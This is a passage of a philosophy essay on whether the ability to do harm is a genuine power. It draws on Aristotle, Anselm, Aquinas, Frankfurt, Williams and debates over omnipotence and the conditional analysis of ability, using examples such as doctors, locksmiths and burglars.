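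Grgić draws a further distinction, similar to the one between general and specific abilities. In his view, a rational power is two-sided when considered as something a person has in general, but one-sided when considered as a power to act here and now. Aristotle says that when someone with such a power desires what it is a power for, and the conditions are right, the person must act accordingly. A doctor who has decided to heal must therefore do so if nothing prevents her, although the knowledge she uses could also serve to harm.

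Doctors can also harm by doing nothing. Aristotle says that a captain causes a shipwreck by being absent if his presence would have saved the ship. Campbell applies this to a doctor who withholds a treatment that would have cured her patient. She can use her knowledge of health to choose what to withhold just as well as she could use it to poison him.

### Why health comes first

Ancient medical writers generally thought of health as a correct balance of elements in the body. On this view, disease is any failure of that balance, and the balance can fail in countless ways that have nothing else in common. A general definition of disease therefore has to mention health, although health can be defined without mentioning disease. Campbell uses this difference to explain Aristotle's remark that the account doesn't cover both results in the same way. The account applies to health directly and to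 disease by negation.

He adds that the order doesn't depend on why people developed medicine. They presumably did so to cure each other, but Aristotle's point would hold even if poisoners had founded the subject, because the asymmetry is between a condition and its absence.

Doctors can define many diseases directly, but explaining why something is a disease requires a positive idea of what a body does when nothing is wrong. Measles, for instance, is an infection with a particular virus. A laboratory can identify the virus without any theory of health, but couldn't explain why its effects on the body are a disease without that positive idea. In the 1970s the philosopher Christopher Boorse defined health as the absence of disease, which seems to reverse Aristotle's order. But he explained disease as a falling short of normal functioning, so he still began with an idea of how a body normally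 works.

If the positive result were always the good one, this asymmetry would give harmful ability a special status, as a secondary ability that depends on knowing the good. That is roughly true in medicine, but not in every field. A pest controller studies what keeps rats alive so that he can kill them, and his legitimate aim is the negative result. Someone who breeds healthy rats and releases them in a rival's restaurant does harm through the positive result. So in some fields producing a condition usually helps and producing its absence usually harms, while in others either result can help or harm.

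The medical pattern doesn't fit the original comparison exactly either, because a healer and a poisoner leave their patients in opposite conditions, while a locksmith and a burglar both leave the lock open. The nearest parallel to medicine is the wider knowledge of how to make a door secure, which is also knowledge of how to leave it insecure. A locksmith with that knowledge could fit a lock well or fit it so that a friend can get in next week, and his choice would determine which he did, as it does for a doctor.

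### One power or two

A doctor who can both heal and harm may have two powers rather than one. Kim Frost posed this problem as a dilemma, which Steward sets out in *Agency as a Two-Way Power* (2020). Suppose that powers differ according to what they are powers to do. If a single description covers everything a supposed two-way power does, the power is really one-way. For example, a man who cries on a different day each week doesn't have a seven-way power, because "crying" covers all the cases. If no single description covers everything, we seem to have two one-way powers that happen to belong to the same person.

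"Opening locks" covers what both the locksmith and the burglar do, so lock-picking falls on the first side of the dilemma, and we can call it a one-way power without leaving anything out. Medicine is harder to describe this way. "Changing the patient's health" covers both healing and harming, but it also covers what a falling roof tile does. "Healing" better describes what medical students learn, but it doesn't cover what a poisoner does.

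Steward accepts that agency has a single kind of manifestation, acting. She calls it two-way because an agent can exercise it or not, even with all prior conditions held fixed. This answers the dilemma for agency, and it fits the doctor who can treat a patient or leave him alone. It doesn't explain what healing has in common with poisoning, since both are actions.

Frost's solution, as Steward reports it, is to give up an assumption Frost calls Canonicalism, which holds that whenever something exercises a power, it does the thing by which we properly specify that power. Without this assumption, we can specify medicine as the power to heal and still count an expert poisoning as an exercise of medicine. Healing and poisoning are exercises of the same power because the doctor's account of health explains how she succeeds at both.

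In a later article, Frost (2026) argues that this makes Aristotle's view the best in the history of Western philosophy. Frost says it is the only view on which both contrary exercises are "no accident" relative to the power. Two ways a surgeon might injure a patient illustrate the idea. If she drops a heavy instrument on his foot, her surgical knowledge doesn't explain the injury, and anyone else could have dropped it. If she cuts an artery because she knows where it runs and that cutting it will kill him, her knowledge explains his death.

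Aristotle says that the account applies to the contrary result "in a sense, accidentally". Campbell takes this to mean that the account reveals disease indirectly, by negation. A result known indirectly needn't come about by luck. The surgeon works out what would kill from what keeps people alive, and this doesn't make her any less reliable.

Frost also thinks that a two-way power requires systematic knowledge. The *Introduction* explains this as an account that reveals rich connections, such as those between health, the even state of the body and its temperature. A man who knows only that a certain berry is deadly can kill with it, but he has no such account. Without knowledge of medicine, he couldn't adjust the dose for a child, and he wouldn't know what to do if the berries were out of season. The doctor who poisons and the man with the berry therefore have different capabilities, even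 if they do equal harm, because the doctor understands more.

A person also can't have systematic knowledge of how to produce one result without knowing how to produce its opposite. Nobody could fully understand health and have no idea what would damage it. A nurse might learn to give a standard dose without learning how large a dose would kill, but then she has learned a routine and not the reasons for it. Trained movements are easier to separate. Despite what Socrates says about boxers, one who has spent years practising how to block may punch badly because he hasn't practised punching. The case for a single power is therefore much stronger for systematic knowledge than for trained movements.

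### Aristotle's answers to Plato

Aristotle criticises the *Hippias Minor* by name in Book Delta of the *Metaphysics*, calling its argument misleading because it assumes that a false man is anyone able to deceive. On Aristotle's account, a false man is fond of falsehoods and chooses them for their own sake. An accountant who can falsify the books better than anyone else in her firm isn't a false person unless she has some liking for falsehood.

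His second criticism concerns the series of examples. Aristotle says that by limping willingly, Socrates means imitating a limp. Someone who does that is better off than a lame man because his legs are sound. But a man who willingly made himself lame would presumably be worse than one who was lame against his will, and the same goes for character. A person who cheats a friend is being dishonest, not imitating dishonesty, because the friend has lost the money.

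This answer works well for the limp but less well for some of Socrates' other examples. A runner who throws a race really does run slowly, though he may pretend to be trying his best. He remains a good runner because "good runner" describes what he can do. To answer Socrates fully, Aristotle needs to show that "good person" describes something other than what a person can do.

In the fifth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes capacities and sciences from states of character. The same capacity or science covers contraries, he says, but a state that is one of two contraries doesn't produce the opposite result. Health makes people walk as healthy people do, not limp. Justice, too, is a state, and it leads people to act justly and to want what is just. So Socrates was wrong to assume that justice must be a power or knowledge, and without that assumption he can't treat the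 just man like the good runner.

A defender of Socrates could point out that an actor needs healthy legs to limp convincingly for three hours. But health is only a condition of his performance, and the ability he exercises is control over his legs. Similarly, a judge who knows exactly what each party deserves is well placed to cheat one of them without detection. If she does, she uses her knowledge of the law and the case, and acts against justice. Aristotle can grant that her knowledge can be used to judge justly or unjustly while denying that her justice can.

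The *Introduction* states Aristotle's view more strongly, saying that the virtue of justice makes it impossible for a just person to act unjustly. The *Topics*, Aristotle's handbook on argument, seems to contradict this. There he warns debaters against defining a thief as someone capable of stealing secretly. Even a god and a good man are capable of doing bad things, he says, but this doesn't make them bad, because we call people bad for what they choose. He adds that capacities are always desirable, even capacities for bad things.

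The two passages are consistent if the impossibility concerns what a just character can lead someone to do. Later in Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle responds to people who think the just man can act unjustly as well as anyone, since he could strike his neighbour or hand over a bribe. Aristotle agrees that such acts are easy, but says that doing them from an unjust character is neither easy nor simply in our power. He compares acting unjustly to practising medicine, which requires using the knife or giving drugs in a certain way. The good man has the physical ability and skill to strike the blow, but lacks the settled character from which an unjust man would strike it.

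Aristotle uses the same distinction to classify people who argue for a living. In the *Rhetoric*, he says that a person's purpose, not his faculty, makes him a sophist. A dialectician, who is trained in argument by question and answer, may have the same faculty without that purpose. Someone who heard only one argument from each might therefore be unable to tell which was the sophist.

The *Rhetoric* also explains why an honest person would want the harmful half of a skill. Aristotle thinks that a speaker should be able to argue for opposite conclusions, though he shouldn't persuade people of what is bad. The ability helps him see what the facts are and refute someone who argues unfairly. Aristotle answers the objection that an unjust speaker could do great harm by saying that this is true of every good thing except virtue, and especially of the most useful ones, such as strength, wealth and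 generalship.

### Whether practical wisdom is an exception

Virtue doesn't fit the pattern because it isn't a capacity. Practical wisdom, which Aristotle calls *phronesis*, is the excellence of deliberating well about how to live and what to do. It is a harder case because it is a form of knowing how to act, so one might expect it to serve good and bad ends as medicine does.

Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom from cleverness, which is the ability to find and carry out the steps to any aim. In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says cleverness deserves praise when the aim is noble and is mere villainy when the aim is bad. Cleverness is thus an ordinary two-way capacity. A clever person can organise a famine relief convoy or a bank fraud, and much of the planning may be the same. Practical wisdom requires cleverness, but Aristotle says it also requires being good.

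This could be only a rule about words. Suppose a wise woman loses her concern for other people overnight but keeps her memory and her ability to plan. Aristotle would say that she is no longer wise, but she can still make all the plans she could make the day before. If practical wisdom is just cleverness plus good aims, then the same cleverness can serve bad ends, though we could no longer call it "practical wisdom".

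The first of Aristotle's two replies is that bad character damages a person's judgement. He says vice deceives us about the starting points of action, the ends from which we deliberate. A cruel man therefore sees the situation differently from a kind one from the start, rather than drawing a different conclusion from the same view of it. This has some merit, but cruelty can also require very accurate perception. A man who wants to humiliate a colleague has to notice what she is ashamed of, and he may notice it sooner than her friends do. But he fails to see that her shame is a reason to stop. If that failure is a kind of blindness, he lacks an ability that practical wisdom includes, but if it is only indifference, he has a wise person's perceptiveness and uses it differently.

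Aristotle's second reply concerns deliberate mistakes. In art, he says, someone who errs willingly is better than someone who errs unwillingly, but in practical wisdom, as in the virtues, the reverse is true. He can therefore accept what Socrates says about runners and archers without extending it to the soul. A teacher who misspells a word on the blackboard to see whether her class is awake is no worse a speller for it, because her reason for the mistake comes from outside spelling. Practical wisdom deals with all of a person's reasons for acting, so no reason outside it could make it sensible to act unwisely on purpose.

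The *Eudemian Ethics* has a version of this argument in a passage whose text is badly damaged. Aristotle observes that people can misuse knowledge, as when someone who can spell a word misspells it on purpose. He says that some higher kind of knowledge directs such misuse, and asks what could direct the misuse of practical wisdom, since no knowledge is higher.

Suppose, though, that a wise man envies his friend and deliberately advises him to marry the wrong person. He has to know what good advice would be to be sure of giving bad advice, so the best adviser seems to be the best misadviser, just as Hippias is the best liar about sums. Aristotle would deny that a man who acts on such envy is wise. But he also distinguishes practical wisdom, which prescribes what to do, from understanding, which only judges it. The envious man can understand perfectly well whom his friend should marry, and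 he can use that understanding to give good or bad advice. He lacks the prescriptive part of wisdom, which would have led him to tell the truth. That part can't serve a bad end because it includes wanting the right end, which also makes it as much a state of character as a capability.

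## Whether the ability to do wrong is a power or a lack

If practical wisdom can't serve a bad end, then a foolish or wicked person can do something that a wise person, while she remains wise, can't. Medieval theologians faced a similar puzzle about God, who they believed could do anything yet could not sin. Some answered that the ability to sin is a weakness rather than a power. If they were right, the burglar differs from an incorruptible locksmith in having a defect, not an extra ability.

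### Anselm on the power to sin

The eleventh-century theologian Anselm, in his dialogue *On Free Will*, rejects the definition of free will as the ability to sin or not to sin. In one of two arguments, the teacher tells his student that God and the good angels can't sin, but that it would be impious to say they have no free will. Their free will differs from ours, but he argues that the same definition must fit both, just as one definition of "animal" fits animals of different kinds. The definition therefore can't mention the ability to sin, because God doesn't have it.

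The other argument compares two wills, one that nothing can turn away from doing right and one that can do either right or wrong. The student at first thinks the second is freer. The teacher replies that someone who is as he ought to be, in a state that is also good for him, is freer if he can't lose that state than if he can fall into something shameful and harmful, as sin always is. Adding the ability to sin therefore makes a will less free, and removing it makes the will freer. Anselm concludes that this ability is neither freedom nor a part of freedom.

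The student gives in quickly, but *The Primal Choice* (Klima 2004) points out that the argument depends on the debatable assumption that a will is freer when it can't sin. Someone who can't lose a good state is more secure, but that may not make him freer. A man can't gamble away savings held in a trust he can't touch, yet most people would say he has less freedom with his money. Klima defends Anselm by linking freedom to reason. On his account, a will that follows reason determines itself, while one that yields to temptation submits to an outside force. This fits a thief who steals on impulse and regrets it, but it is a poorer description of one who has calmly planned the theft for two weeks.

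Anselm himself defines free choice as the power to preserve uprightness of will for its own sake. He reaches this definition by asking what free will was for before anyone had sinned. Angels and human beings didn't need it to acquire an upright will, because God had created them with one. Nor did they receive it to sin by abandoning that uprightness, or to recover it afterwards, since God meant them never to lose it. They must have received it to keep their wills upright, and to do so for the right reason. Gibson's *Anselm on Freedom and Grace* illustrates why the reason matters with Anselm's example of a person who gives money to the poor to gain a reputation and so deserves no praise.

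He thinks that sinners keep this power even when they have no uprightness left to preserve. A person with good eyesight can't see a mountain if it isn't there, if it is dark, or if his eyes are shut, but nobody would say he has lost his sight. This is close to the distinction between general and specific abilities. The sinner has the general ability to keep his will upright but can't use it until God restores the uprightness he has lost.

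The student also asks how the devil and the first man could have sinned freely if the ability to sin has nothing to do with freedom. Anselm answers that nothing forced them, so they sinned through a free will, but by its power of sinning rather than the power that made it free. In the *Proslogion*, an earlier work that Klima quotes, he had denied that the ability to sin is a power at all. He wrote that anyone who can lie or become corrupt can do so "not by power but by impotence", because the more he can do such things, the more power adversity has over him. *On Free Will* similarly points out that when we say a weak man "can be defeated" by a strong man, the power belongs to the strong man.

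The comparison doesn't fit sin as Anselm describes it. He says that temptation never overpowers anyone, and that a will that gives in "is not conquered by another power but by itself". If no one else's power is at work, the wrongdoer must be using a power of their own. When we say that a house "can be burgled", we mean that burglars are able to burgle it, and it would be strange to add that this ability belongs to someone other than the burglars.

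Although Anselm held that the ability to sin is not part of freedom, he thought a created being must once have had it to deserve credit for being just. Gibson describes Anselm's thought experiment about an angel to whom God gives only one motive. With only a desire for happiness, the angel could never act for the sake of justice. With only a desire for justice, it would will justly out of necessity, and God would deserve the credit. For an angel's justice to be its own, it must have been able to act unjustly. According to Klima's summary, the good angels lost this ability after they chose rightly, because God then gave them everything they could want.

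### Aquinas on falling short

Aquinas considers the same puzzle in *God's Power*, one of the questions in his *Summa Theologiae*. An objector argues that sinning is doing something, so God can't do everything, because He can't sin. Aquinas replies that to sin is to fall short of a perfect action, so being able to sin is being able to fall short, which is incompatible with being all-powerful.

Earlier in the same question, Aquinas distinguishes active power from passive power. A fire's ability to heat a pan is active, and the pan's ability to become hot is passive. He says that things act insofar as they are complete and undergo change insofar as they are deficient. Omnipotence consists only of active power, so God can be omnipotent without being able to be moved or changed. Aquinas treats the ability to sin in much the same way, as something a perfect agent would not have, though he doesn't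 call it a passive power.

Aquinas then has to explain Aristotle's remark in the *Topics* that even a god can do bad things. He suggests that Aristotle may have meant that God could do evil if He wanted to. This can be true even though God could never want to, just as it is true that if a man is a donkey, he has four feet. Aquinas also suggests that Aristotle may have meant acts that seem evil now but would be good if God did them, or that he was speaking of pagan gods such as Jupiter.

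The objector can still insist that a sinner does something. Aquinas's reply works only if what makes an act bad is something missing from it. This view is the privation account of evil, which Augustine had made standard in Christian thought. A privation is the absence of something that ought to be present. Blindness is a privation in a man but not in a stone, because stones aren't meant to see. Elsewhere in the *Summa*, Aquinas notes that if every absence were an evil, a man would be bad for not being as strong as a lion.

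He also uses the example of a limp. The movement in a limp comes from the power to walk, and its crookedness comes from a bent leg, so there is no separate power of limping. By the same reasoning, everything active in a sin comes from ordinary human powers, and its badness comes from a defect in how the person uses them.

Many philosophers doubt that all evil is merely the absence of some good. Severe pain seems to be more than the absence of comfort, and a torturer seems to add something terrible to the world. A defender can reply that pain is real but the evil lies in the damage it signals, though this is hard to believe of pain that signals no damage. Solving the puzzle about sin requires only the narrower claim that the badness of a wrong *choice* is always something missing from it.

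Aquinas then has to say what is missing. Barnwell, in *The Problem with Aquinas's Original Discovery*, explains why this is difficult. The defect can't be in the sinner's understanding, because ignorance reduces guilt, so Aquinas places it in the will. But if the sinner is to blame for this defect, he must have sinned in causing it, and that earlier sin would need another defect to explain it, and so on without end.

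To stop the regress, Aquinas compares the sinner to a carpenter. A carpenter does nothing wrong by leaving his ruler on the bench while he isn't cutting, but he goes wrong when he starts to cut without it. Similarly, nobody can think about moral rules all the time, so not thinking about them isn't in itself a fault. The fault begins when someone makes a choice without using the rule that applies to it.

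Barnwell considers two readings of the claim that a wrongdoer "fails to use the rule" and thinks that neither succeeds. On the first, an adulterer, say, isn't thinking about the rule against adultery. He wasn't at fault when it slipped his mind, and if nothing has since reminded him to look for a rule, it is hard to see why he is to blame for not recalling it. On the second, the wrongdoer has the rule in mind but doesn't choose in accordance with it. Most burglars surely know they aren't allowed in, which is why they work quietly. But saying that such a man "fails to use the rule" adds little to saying that he knowingly broke it.

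### Must an all-powerful being be able to do evil?

In 1969 the philosopher Nelson Pike revived the objector's side of the argument in an article called *Omnipotence and God's Ability to Sin*. Morriston (2001), in *Omnipotence and necessary moral perfection*, presents the problem as three plausible claims about some state of affairs so bad that nothing could justify it, such as the endless torture of all innocent creatures:

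1. If God is necessarily morally perfect, He doesn't bring about this torture in any possible world, meaning any way that things could have been.
2. If God is omnipotent, He has the power to bring it about.
3. If He has the power to bring it about, He does so in at least one possible world.

Together, these claims imply that God can't be both omnipotent and necessarily perfect. According to Morriston, Pike resolved this conflict by keeping God's omnipotence and accepting that God is morally perfect in fact but not in every possible world.

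Morriston thinks the most promising reply is to deny that God must use each of His powers in some possible world. On this reply, God would succeed in torturing the innocent if He chose to, but He could never choose to. Morriston calls the power to succeed if one chooses "conditional power" and distinguishes it from "basic power", the power to make the choice. He argues that conditional power isn't enough for omnipotence. His example is a being who would succeed in making a purple shirt if she chose to, but who is so averse to purple that she can never choose to. He thinks we would know at once that she wasn't omnipotent.

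Morriston then imagines a being, D, who has as much conditional power as God but can choose only evil things and whatever is needed for them. D can easily torture children but can't create a sunset unless some greater evil requires it. Few people would call D all-powerful. Morriston asks why we should judge God differently, since God's choices are just as limited in the opposite direction.

Aquinas would answer that the two limits are not alike. If choosing evil means failing to get what one is really trying for, then D is bound to fail and God cannot fail. Morriston concedes that his argument assumes a genuine power to choose evil. But he thinks most of his opponents must assume it too, because they explain why evil exists by saying that God gave people a valuable freedom to choose between right and wrong. If this freedom were only a liability to fail, it would be hard to see why it was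 worth giving.

Mawson (2002), in *Omnipotence and necessary moral perfection are compatible*, replies with the case of Mr A, who wants to leave his wife for another woman without losing half his money in a divorce. He takes his wife out on their yacht, pushes her overboard and claims on her life insurance. He knows that murder is wrong, and no desire overwhelms him, but he judges that his future happiness matters more. Mawson concludes that Aquinas left out a kind of wrongdoing that involves neither moral ignorance nor weakness of will. He still calls the ability to do it a liability because, if God exists, nobody can reach his own ultimate good by doing wrong, so Mr A has misjudged his reasons. In *Are omnipotence and necessary moral perfection compatible?* (2003), Morriston answers that an ability may be a genuine power even if it is better to lack it, so the best possible being may not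 be omnipotent.

In *Freedom, human and divine*, Mawson (2005) changed his mind about human beings, arguing that the ability to do wrong is a power for us, although it would be a liability for God. He imagines that you open a friend's letters while she is away and find three job offers. You know that it would be wrong for her to take one of the jobs, and that she would be unhappy in it. You could hide that letter, but most people feel there is some reason to tell her about it. Mawson infers that it is good for her to have the choice, even if she would be mistaken to take the job. People have limited means and knowledge, so they can reasonably believe that they have to do wrong to get something they want. God never has to do wrong to get what He wants, and knows this, so the ability would only enable Him to act unreasonably.

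This argument depends on defining a power as an ability that is good to have. Mawson says that he can accidentally ruin the dinner when he helps his wife in the kitchen, and that losing this ability would leave him with fewer abilities but make him a more powerful chef. Morriston (2005), in *Power, liability, and the free-will defence*, rejects the definition and holds that making a choice is always an exercise of power, whether or not that power is good to have.

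This disagreement matters less for the burglar than it seems to. Even Mawson accepts that doing wrong is an *ability*, and he withholds the word "power" only when the ability isn't worth having. His kitchen example is also about accidents, whereas a burglar picks a lock deliberately and skillfully, just as Hippias would give wrong answers about sums.

### Wolf's asymmetry

In her 1980 article *Asymmetrical Freedom*, Susan Wolf defended a related view about moral responsibility without appealing to theology. She argued that a person is responsible for a bad act only if she could have done otherwise, but can be responsible for a good act even if she could not have. It would be unfair to blame someone whose upbringing left her unable to see or act on the reasons against what she did. But when people say that a witness "cannot tell a lie", they are praising her for her honesty.

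Wolf holds that responsibility depends on the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. Someone who acts well for good reasons is using that ability, so she doesn't also need to be able to act badly. Someone who acts badly isn't using it, so she is responsible only if she had it and could have acted better. Like Anselm, Wolf ties freedom to an ability to do right. But her view seems to allow credit even for an angel that could only will justly, provided it understood why justice mattered.

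The main objection to Wolf is that people can also be responsible for bad acts they couldn't have avoided. Harry Frankfurt made such cases famous in 1969. Suppose a burglar decides on his own to rob a house. Unknown to him, a gang has put a device in his brain that would have made him decide to rob it if he had begun to hesitate. He never hesitates, so the device does nothing. He couldn't have done otherwise, yet he seems as guilty as any other burglar. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza used cases of this kind to argue that the same conditions for responsibility apply to good and bad acts.

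A defender of Wolf can reply that the idle device leaves the burglar's general ability to respond to reasons intact, although it would have stopped him from using that ability that night. This reply preserves the asymmetry only if "could have done otherwise" refers to a general ability. And even if Wolf is right, she has shown only that good people can deserve credit without the ability to do wrong. It doesn't follow that people who have this ability lack something.

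### The burglar who opens the lock perfectly

Suppose a burglar picks a lock in under a minute without leaving a scratch. A carpenter who cuts without his ruler may spoil the board, but the burglar's work on the lock has no flaw. If the burglar lacks something, the lack must be in his willing.

Aquinas could accept this. In *Free Choice*, part of his *Disputed Questions on Truth*, he says that a deed that earns merit in God's eyes differs from one that doesn't in how a person does it, not in what he does. Whatever one man does out of love for God, another can do without merit. Similarly, a locksmith and a burglar can do the same thing to a lock, but only the locksmith's choice takes account of what the owner wants.

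However, the burglar's choice may lack something other than an ability. He can probably respect other people's property when it suits him, and he could have walked past the house. He ignores the owner's wishes, which is different from being unable to consider them. If he couldn't understand why they mattered, he would lack an ability, but he would also be less blameworthy on Aquinas's view that ignorance reduces guilt. The privation account therefore works best for a fully guilty burglar if what he lacks is concern for the owner.

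The burglar gets into the house because he wants the jewellery and knows how to open the lock. His lack of concern only removes a reason to stay out. This supports part of Aquinas's view, since we can explain the burglary by an ordinary skill, an ordinary desire and a missing concern, without a special power to do wrong, just as we can explain a limp without a special power of limping.

Someone who rejects the theology can accept that explanation, but has less reason to call the ability to do wrong a weakness. Aquinas thought that everyone ultimately seeks a happiness found only in God, so a sinner always misses what he most deeply wants. If Aquinas was wrong about this, Mr A may have got exactly what he wanted. He has still fallen short of a moral standard, but philosophers dispute whether moral reasons always outweigh other reasons, so it is unclear whether he has also acted unreasonably.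 "Weakness" is still the right word for a man who sincerely resolves to give up stealing and then steals again, because he fails by his own standards, but it doesn't describe a skilled burglar who is content with his trade.

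## Whether someone who could never bring themselves to do harm lacks an ability

If a burglar who is content to steal isn't weak, perhaps a locksmith who could never bring himself to steal lacks an ability. Some people have the strength and knowledge to do a cruel thing and still say, truthfully, that they can't. Suppose a farmer tells a farmhand to drown a litter of healthy kittens. The farmhand is strong enough, has a full bucket and knows how to do it, but he looks at the kittens and says he can't.

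People might say "I can't" about drowning kittens for different reasons. A man with both arms in plaster can't do it because he can't lift anything. A man with a phobia of cats can't pick a kitten up, though he has no objection to drowning them and wants it done. Another man decides that he could sell the kittens instead, and says "I can't" only to be polite, as people do when they decline a dinner invitation because they have other plans. The farmhand who can't bring himself to drown the kittens isn't injured or phobic, and he isn't politely declining because he prefers another option.

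### What "I can't" means

Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, describes volitional necessity, a limit on what a person can bring himself to do. He starts from David Hume's remark that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Frankfurt agrees that this preference involves no mistake in logic, but he thinks anyone who had it would be mad, because he would be ready to make a choice that the rest of us couldn't make under any circumstances. Frankfurt calls such a choice unthinkable but not inconceivable, since we can easily imagine someone destroying the world to avoid a scratched finger, whereas nobody can conceive of a round square.

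An unthinkable act also differs from one that a person has only decided against. If someone weighed destroying the world and concluded that it was a bad idea on balance, Frankfurt says that his having to weigh it would show that something was wrong with him. The man who hopes to sell the kittens has only made a decision, which he might reverse if the farmer offered him more than they were worth, but more money wouldn't sway the farmhand. Frankfurt adds that a person may even judge that he ought to do something and then find that he can't. A soldier might convince himself that he ought to torture a prisoner to find a hidden bomb, then pick up the pliers and put them down again.

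Frankfurt traces these limits to what a person can't help caring about, and above all to love, by which he means an involuntary concern for something for its own sake. The farmhand didn't choose to care about animals and couldn't stop by deciding to. The man who is afraid of cats didn't choose his phobia either, but the two can differ in whether they accept their motives as their own. Frankfurt imagines suddenly wanting to kill the son he loves. The desire is real, but it revolts him and he doesn't treat it as a reason to act. If he couldn't resist it, it would still move him against his will. The man with the phobia could say the same of his fear, whereas the farmhand's horror comes from a concern he wants to keep.

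On this account, unkind people can also be subject to volitional necessity. Frankfurt says that a person can love almost anything, and that he knows of no convincing argument that morality must always come first. A gangster might be unable to bring himself to inform on his brother, and a man devoted to his family's honour might be unable to bring himself to spare an enemy.

Bernard Williams (1993) discusses a narrower group of cases in *Moral Incapacity*. He sets aside people who can't take part in moral life at all and focuses on incapacities that are "an expression of the moral life", the sort we usually mean to praise when we say that someone wasn't capable of acting in a certain way. He distinguishes these from psychological incapacities by their connection with deliberation. The farmhand can consider what drowning the kittens would involve and conclude "I can't", and in doing so he discovers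 something about himself. The man with the phobia could decide that there was every reason to pick up the kitten and still be unable to touch it.

The two men also know about their incapacities in different ways. *Knowledge of Moral Incapacity* extends Williams's theory with ideas from the philosopher Richard Moran, who holds that people often know their own attitudes by considering the reasons for them, without having to observe themselves. A man may learn that he has a phobia by noticing that he has backed away from the cat again. The farmhand can consider his reasons against drowning a litter and know that he couldn't do it, without having repeatedly tried and failed.

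The soldier is a harder case for Williams than for Frankfurt. He decided after deliberation that he should torture, so his inability to do it doesn't seem to be a conclusion of that deliberation. Williams could say that the soldier had left out something he cared about, or that his inability is only psychological. Frankfurt can count it as volitional necessity either way, because he locates the limit in the will and allows that it can hold even against a person's own judgement.

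*Moral incapacity and deliberation* (1999) considers three difficulties for Williams. The first concerns Martin Luther's claim that he could do no other than stand by what he had written. A sceptic will say that Luther was able to recant, since he had a voice and knew the words. Second, a person's moral incapacities can conflict, as when a witness can neither lie in court nor betray a friend. Third, some people say "I can't" without deliberating.

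The paper answers the last point by appealing to possible deliberation. The farmhand may recoil at once, but he would have reached the same conclusion if he had thought about it. The paper also adds the condition "other things being equal" to deal with conflicts, and argues that the necessity remains. The farmhand might manage to drown the kittens if it were the only way to save a child, yet still be unable to do it to please a farmer. Similarly, water can't boil at 90 degrees at sea level, although it does on a high mountain.

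The sceptic's point is harder to answer, because someone who can't do a thing and someone who can but never will may behave identically all their lives. People can also be wrong about what they are able to do. The farmhand may sincerely say "I can't" this year and find next year, when he badly needs to keep his job, that he can.

### What would happen if he tried

The sceptic about Luther can appeal to the conditional analysis, a simple theory of ability that goes back to G. E. Moore's *Ethics* (1912). On this theory, a person is able to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. Other versions replace "tried" with "chose" or "wanted". Many philosophers liked the theory because it allows people to have been able to act otherwise even if earlier causes determined everything they did. It also explains why the man in plaster is unable to drown the kittens, since he would fail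 if he tried. The farmhand would succeed, so on this theory he has the ability.

Suppose a humane locksmith has such a horror of robbing people that he never tries to burgle a certain house, though anyone with his skill could get into it. If he did try, he would open the door as easily as he does at work, so the conditional analysis implies that he can burgle the house. A second locksmith, equally skilled and honest, forces himself as far as the door, but his horror then leaves his hands unable to hold the pick. He has tried and failed, so the analysis implies that he can't burgle the house. The two locksmiths get opposite verdicts only because horror affects one later than the other.

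A better-known objection is Keith Lehrer's 1968 example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Lehrer imagines being offered a bowl of sweets, some of them red. He has a pathological aversion to the red ones, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. His hand works normally, so he would take a red one if he chose to. But he can't choose to, and so he is "utterly unable to touch one". The conditional is therefore true of him even though he lacks the ability.

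Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, call cases like this averted attempts. In one of their examples, Betty is in a coma and can't raise her arm. If she tried to raise it, she would no longer be in a coma, so her arm would go up. Similarly, a man with a phobia of spiders would try to touch one only if he had lost the phobia, and then nothing would stop him. The conditional analysis, on which people can do something if they would do it if they tried, wrongly counts both as able, because their impediment would already be gone in any situation where they tried.

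The humane locksmith's case has the same structure. He would attempt a burglary only if he had lost his horror of it, and then he would succeed. Anyone who agrees with Lehrer about the sweets therefore has a reason to say that the locksmith can't burgle. Frankfurt's distinction between motives a person accepts and motives he rejects may explain why we admire the locksmith and feel sorry for the man with the sweets, but it doesn't avoid this result, because neither man can make the attempt.

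They might still respond differently to an emergency. If a child were trapped in a burning house, the locksmith would pick the lock at once without asking the owner. This would not be burglary, because he wouldn't mean to steal anything or hurt anyone. The man with the aversion might be unable to touch a red sweet even to save a life. So the locksmith is able to try to open a stranger's door without permission, but he is unable to set out to rob the person who lives there.

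Donald Davidson thought the trouble with the conditional analysis came from words like "try", because we can always ask whether the person is able to try. He proposed instead that someone can do a thing intentionally if he would do it given desires and beliefs that made it reasonable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, this proposal doesn't help with the sweets, because the man's aversion prevents him from having the desire. The locksmith might burgle a house if he wanted the jewellery more than he cared about its owner, but he can't want it that much.

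### Skill without the option

The conditional analysis can also imply that someone lacks an ability they have. A good golfer may try to sink an easy putt and miss, even though she is able to sink putts like it. A defender of the analysis can reply that she still had the general ability and lacked only the specific ability to sink this one. The same distinction might seem to settle the locksmith's case, since he could have the general ability to burgle houses but lack the specific ability to burgle this house tonight.

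Vetter and Jaster hold, however, that someone with a phobia of spiders lacks both the general and the specific ability to touch one. A tennis player without a racquet can serve again as soon as somebody lends her one, but a person with a phobia still has it when the circumstances change. The same is true of the locksmith's humanity. His general ability includes burglary if it is just his skill, but not if it is what he could do in a wide range of circumstances without a change in his character.

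The philosopher Rogers Albritton suggested another defense of the conditional analysis, limiting it to non-psychological ability. The man in plaster lacks this sort of ability, while the farmhand and the man with the phobia have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that our ordinary notion of ability also has psychological requirements.

*Agency and Practical Abilities* argues instead that a phobia, like grief or anxiety, is a roadblock, and that removing a roadblock doesn't give anyone a new ability. Suppose a woman who can ride a bicycle and recite a poem gets so drunk that she does both badly. It would be odd to say that she acquires two new abilities when she sobers up. The same goes for a locksmith who loses his horror of burglary overnight, since he has no new skill to learn.

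The paper also warns of a regress. If a person needs both an ability and the ability to exercise it, she may then need a third ability to exercise the second, and so on. But someone who thinks the locksmith must be able to try can avoid the regress. They may mean only that nothing makes trying impossible for him, and that doesn't require another skill.

### Masks and missing attempts

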